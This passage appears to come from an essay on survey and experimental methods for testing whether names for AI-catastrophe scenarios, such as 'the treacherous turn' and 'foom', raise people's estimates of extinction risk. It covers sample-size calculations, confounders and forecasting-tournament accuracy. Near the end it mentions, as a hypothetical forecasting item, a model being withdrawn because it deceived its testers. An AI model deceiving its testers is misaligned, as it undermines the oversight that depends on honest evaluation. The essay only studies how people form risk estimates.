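Learning a name may change how likely someone thinks catastrophe is, but this effect is hard to isolate because other things influence both. Reading the argument behind the name can change someone's estimate, and it often teaches them the name too, because writers usually introduce names in the middle of arguments. People who are already worried tend to stay worried and to read the literature where the names appear. New AI systems can frighten people and give journalists a reason to explain the jargon. Learning the name can also lead people to read the argument, because a catchy phrase can make them look up what it means.

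A confounder is anything that affects both whether people learn a name and how likely they later think catastrophe is. AI news and people's earlier estimates of the risk, for example, can make those who know the name more worried on average even if the name has no effect. If researchers randomly choose who sees the name, these confounders no longer influence who sees it. Without random assignment, researchers have to measure every confounder and compare people who are alike in all of them.

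Even when two groups read the same argument, with the name in only one version, the name can change what readers believe about the scenario. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) give the example that calling an imaginary country "a democracy" also changes people's beliefs about where it is. They reviewed scenario-based experiments and found any awareness of this problem in only 14% of them. Readers who see a heading such as "The treacherous turn" might similarly infer that experts have studied the scenario, which could produce a label effect without any reification.

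Researchers can check for this by asking both groups how many experts they think have written about the scenario. If the answers differ, readers have inferred something from the name about the scenario's origins. Dafoe and colleagues also tested ways to prevent such inferences. Asking people to consider a scenario in the abstract didn't work, and stating background details helped only with those details and closely related ones. Having chance determine the feature under study within the scenario tended to help with all background beliefs. For AI, researchers could tell readers that a computer had picked the name at random from a list, although this might make readers pay more attention to the name or take it less seriously.

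In a well-known experiment on American social policy, support for spending was about 17 to 20 points higher on a 100-point scale when the question said "assistance to the poor" instead of "welfare" (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*). The result is hard to interpret because the two phrases may bring different programmes and recipients to mind, so people may not have been judging the same thing. The question also asked what people wanted, not what they thought would happen.

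Growing concern about a risk can also lead people to coin a term for it, because people name the things they keep talking about. Suppose a group of researchers sees a worrying result in January, and their average estimate of catastrophe rises from 5% to 15%. They discuss the scenario every week and coin a name for it in March. If they were surveyed only in December and June, the name would seem to have tripled their estimate. Monthly surveys would show that the estimate rose before the name existed.

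The terms that people still use may also be a biased sample. Writers coin many names, and readers probably forget most of those attached to scenarios they find unconvincing. Anyone who studied only the surviving terms would then find that people tend to believe in named scenarios, even if the names had no effect. Researchers could correct for this by listing every term coined on a forum in a given year, including those that nobody used again.

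In survey data, the effect of new AI systems is harder to separate from the effect of a new term. More frequent surveys help only if the system and the term appear at different times, and p(doom) reached newspapers in the same year as GPT-4. Researchers need a comparison group that followed the same news without learning the term.

Even a randomized experiment can underestimate a name's effect if participants already know the name. Someone who recognises the scenario may think of "the treacherous turn" even when that heading is removed. If 40% of participants already know the term and seeing it again has no effect on them, while everyone else's estimate rises by 1 point, the experiment will find an average effect of 0.6 points. An experiment on AI safety researchers might find no effect, because any effect could have happened years ago. Asking participants beforehand whether they know the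 term would reveal it to the control group, and asking afterwards would rely on them remembering whether they had seen it before that day. Using invented names for unfamiliar scenarios avoids these problems.

In a study that lasts for months, people in the control group may hear the name from someone else. If 30% of them do, and it affects them as much as it affects the other group, a true effect of 1 point will look like 0.7 points. A single online session largely prevents this. A longer study can assign whole classes or discussion groups, so that people who talk to each other see the same version.

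When a survey recruits new people each time, its average can also change because different people answered. Following the same people solves this problem only if they keep answering. Kestin and Soares received 129 answers before the Harvard event and 113 after it, but only 89 people answered both times, so the comparison lost about 31% of the original respondents after roughly an hour. If frightened people are more likely to leave or to stay, the change among the remaining people will be misleading. Researchers should at least check whether the people who left had answered differently at the start from those who stayed.

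### An experiment with invented names

The four-group experiment would work best with scenarios that few people have heard of. Researchers could write several short descriptions of how AI might cause a catastrophe and invent an ominous name and a bland one for each, such as "the quiet harvest" and "Type 4 transition". They would randomly assign each person a scenario and which name, if any, appeared above it. Using several scenarios would prevent the result from depending on one unusually effective name.

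*Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) distinguishes passive control groups, which receive no information, from active control groups, which receive different information. This distinction is also useful for studying names. Suppose the average estimate is 13.0% without a name, 13.2% with the bland name and 14.0% with the ominous one. Having any name would add 0.2 points, and the ominous wording would add another 0.8. McDermott's G0034 would be an even blander name.

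Participants should estimate both the probability of the scenario they read about and the total probability that AI causes extinction by 2100, because a name could make people think one scenario is more likely and others less likely without changing their total.

For this experiment to measure the label effect, the versions must differ only in the name, and participants must not already know the name. Researchers can control both fairly well. Participants might guess the experiment's purpose and try to give the expected answer, but this is probably a small problem. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five experiments with more than 12,000 participants and gave people information about the researchers' intentions. The treatment effects did not change.

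A bigger problem is that nobody already uses an invented name like "the quiet harvest", whereas people do use "foom". Hemmatian and Sloman found that a label has more influence when people think a community uses it. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen group of participants that AI researchers commonly use the invented name, then explain at the end that this was false. This would imitate the reputation of a common term, but not the effect of hearing friends use it for years.

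Participants also have to read the text, which people outside a survey may not do. *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) compared three survey experiments about Medicare and immigration with real events on the same topics. Information changed people's knowledge and attitudes in the experiments, but two real government announcements had a discernible effect only among people who were exposed to them. An experiment on a name therefore estimates its effect on people who see it, not on the whole public.

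### How many people would it need?

AI Impacts' short arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 points. If a name had an effect that large, and estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points, slightly more than among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, the earlier formula, with the same 80% chance of detecting the effect, gives a group size of

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 1.3² ≈ 5,800.

If the experiment found no difference at all, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.9 to +0.9 points, which would be good evidence against a label effect as large as that of a whole argument. The two groups would total 11,600 people, only slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments.

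A name probably has a smaller effect than an argument, so a study would need more people to detect it. An effect a third as large requires nine times as many people, because the sample size needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

Asking everyone for a baseline estimate before they read anything can reduce the number of participants needed. If the baseline has a correlation of r with the final estimate, the study needs 1 − r² times as many participants. With a correlation of 0.8, that is 1 − 0.64, or 36% of the original number.

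| True label effect | People per group, no baseline question | People per group, baseline correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 points | 5,800 | 2,100 |
| 0.65 points | 23,200 | 8,400 |
| 0.43 points | 52,200 | 18,800 |

A correlation of 0.8 between baseline and later answers, which is plausible at least for political opinions, would cut the standard error by 40%. In the experiments where Jordan and colleagues showed different texts to different people, asking a baseline question cut it by 31% to 48%.

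But answering the question beforehand may change how people respond to the text. In six studies, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found that asking the question twice tended to give the same results as ordinary experiments. Jordan and colleagues then tested this with 13,163 people and found that it made the measured effects about 20% smaller on average. If the same happened here, a true effect of 1.3 points would be measured as 1.04 points, and each group would need about 3,300 people, which is still far fewer than 5,800.

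The effects may have shrunk because people wanted to appear consistent. Researchers could reduce this pressure by first asking a related question, such as how likely nuclear war is to cause extinction. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of nuclear and biological risks. But a related question would probably correlate less with the final answer. If the correlation were 0.5, asking it would reduce the number of people needed only to 75% of what it would otherwise be, or about 4,350 per group.

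Asking the baseline question in a separate survey a week earlier might help people forget their answers, but some wouldn't return for the second one. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* notes that the promised gains in precision depend on the design not affecting the sample size. If a third of people dropped out, researchers would have to recruit about 3,150 per group to end up with 2,100.

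Showing each person the same scenario with and without its name could understate the name's effect, although it would save even more. Suppose the name truly raises answers by 1 point. People who see the unnamed version first give an answer 1 point higher when the name appears. People who see the named version first still remember the name when they read the unnamed one, so their answer doesn't change. Averaging the two groups gives 0.5 points, half the true effect.

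*Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that this method gives the right answer only if the average carryover from the first reading is the same in both orders. That is unlikely here, because only people who have seen the name can remember it. The paper also shows that, under mild conditions, a test for unequal carryover is less likely to detect it than an ordinary test on the first answers is to detect an effect of the same size. Finding no significant difference in carryover is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Having each person read two different scenarios, one with a name and one without, would be safer.

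### Studying terms that people already use

An experiment with invented names can't show how "foom" has affected people who have used it since 2008. Researchers would need data on real terms, but the usual methods for analyzing such data depend on assumptions that are hard to defend for AI.

One method is to survey a new random sample every month before and after somebody coins a term. Suppose the average estimate had been rising by 0.2 percentage points a month and then rose by 1.2 points in the month after the coinage. The extra point would be evidence of an effect if the old trend would otherwise have continued. But the argument in the essay that introduced the term, or the release of a new AI system, could have caused the increase instead. Most terms also spread too slowly to cause a sudden jump. If 2% more of the sample learned a term each month and learning it raised their estimates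 by 1 point, the average would rise by only 0.02 points a month.

Researchers would do better to study a renaming than a newly coined term for a new idea, because when writers adopt a new name for an argument that their readers already know, the argument doesn't change. They would still have to find a case where nothing else important happened at the same time, and where writers hadn't chosen the new name because concern was already changing.

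Another method compares communities that adopted a term at different times. Suppose a forum starts using a term a year before an academic mailing list does. During that year, the forum's average estimate rises from 20% to 24% and the mailing list's rises from 8% to 10%. Both communities followed the same news, so researchers subtract the mailing list's 2-point rise from the forum's 4-point rise and attribute the remaining 2 points to the term.

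This assumes that without the term, both averages would have risen by the same number of points. If news instead raises estimates in proportion to their starting level, the forum's average should have risen by a quarter, as the mailing list's did, to 25%. Its actual average was 24%, so under this assumption the term seems to have lowered it by 1 point. Several years of earlier surveys could show which assumption fits better, but they couldn't rule out that the forum adopted the term because its members were becoming worried faster, or that people on the mailing list had been reading the forum.

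Researchers could survey a panel of the same people every few months, asking how likely they think catastrophe is and which terms they know. This could show whether a person's estimate rose before or after they learned a term, which would help distinguish the term's effect on worry from the tendency of worried people to learn the terms. Researchers would have to avoid teaching people the terms, since someone unfamiliar with "sharp left turn" might look it up after the survey. Asking only a random part of the panel about each term would show whether the questions had an effect.

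The panel's main weakness is that people must learn the name when nothing else is changing their minds. Someone who reads Soares's essay can come across the name and the argument together, and more surveys can't separate their effects. The most informative participants would be those who encountered the argument in plain words and learned its name months later. There may not be many of them, and they may have learned the name because the argument had worried them.

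An online course on AI risk could avoid most of these problems by randomly giving half of its discussion groups readings with the usual names and the other half the same readings with plain descriptions instead. Participants would use the terms for weeks, which is more like taking part in a forum than reading a single paragraph is. Some people given the descriptions would find the names online anyway, and people who sign up for such a course aren't typical of the public.

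Members of a discussion group also influence each other, so ten of them provide less information than ten strangers. If each group has m members whose answers have a correlation of ρ with each other, the study needs 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times as many people, or 1.45 times as many for groups of ten with a correlation of 0.05. If baseline answers have a correlation of 0.8 with final answers, detecting an effect of 1.3 points would take about 3,000 people for each version of the course, which few courses could provide. Detecting an effect of 3 points would take about 570 people in 57 groups for each version, which is more realistic and would still test the claim that the vocabulary strongly affects people who use it regularly.

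### Would a higher estimate be an inflated one?

Suppose one of these studies found that names raise estimates by 3 points. Critics of the vocabulary would probably call this inflation, but that assumes the estimates weren't too low to begin with. The 2022 tournament shows that sceptical forecasters can make large mistakes too. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known, including four about progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened:

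| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The observed score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The observed score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The observed score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
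| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. They also gave much lower estimates of extinction risk. The forecasting contests that Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023 had similar results. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine learning researchers had become better at predicting test scores by the second year, but superforecasters still expected too little progress.

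The four results don't prove that the superforecasters are also wrong about extinction. Better language models probably contributed to all four, so the surprises weren't independent. Across all the questions that could be scored, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

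The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each person's accuracy on these short-run questions with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. More accurate forecasters did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of extinction risk than the others.

Faster progress in AI is also only part of the case for expecting extinction. The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.38% by 2100. Somebody could reach that figure by assigning a 40% chance to sufficiently powerful AI and a 0.95% chance to such an AI causing extinction (0.4 × 0.95% = 0.38%). If they became certain that powerful AI was coming, their estimate would rise to 0.95%, less than a third of the AI experts' 3%. In this hypothetical example, most of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do, and mathematics test scores provide little evidence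 about that.

Waiting won't settle this question as it settled the one about the Olympiad. If humanity is still here in 2100, someone who gave extinction a 0.38% chance and someone who gave it 30% will both have thought that outcome more likely than not. The tournament has more questions that end in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer will be further evidence about who understands the pace of AI, but not direct evidence about extinction.

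Researchers could test for inflation more directly by using events that will soon either happen or not. They could describe 100 possible AI incidents in the coming year, such as a company withdrawing a model because it deceived its testers, and randomly show forecasters each description with or without a name. Suppose the average estimate is 10% without names and 13% with them. The names made the forecasts less accurate if 8 of the incidents happen, and more accurate if 20 do. To apply the result to p(doom), researchers would have to assume that names affect forecasts of extinction in the same way.
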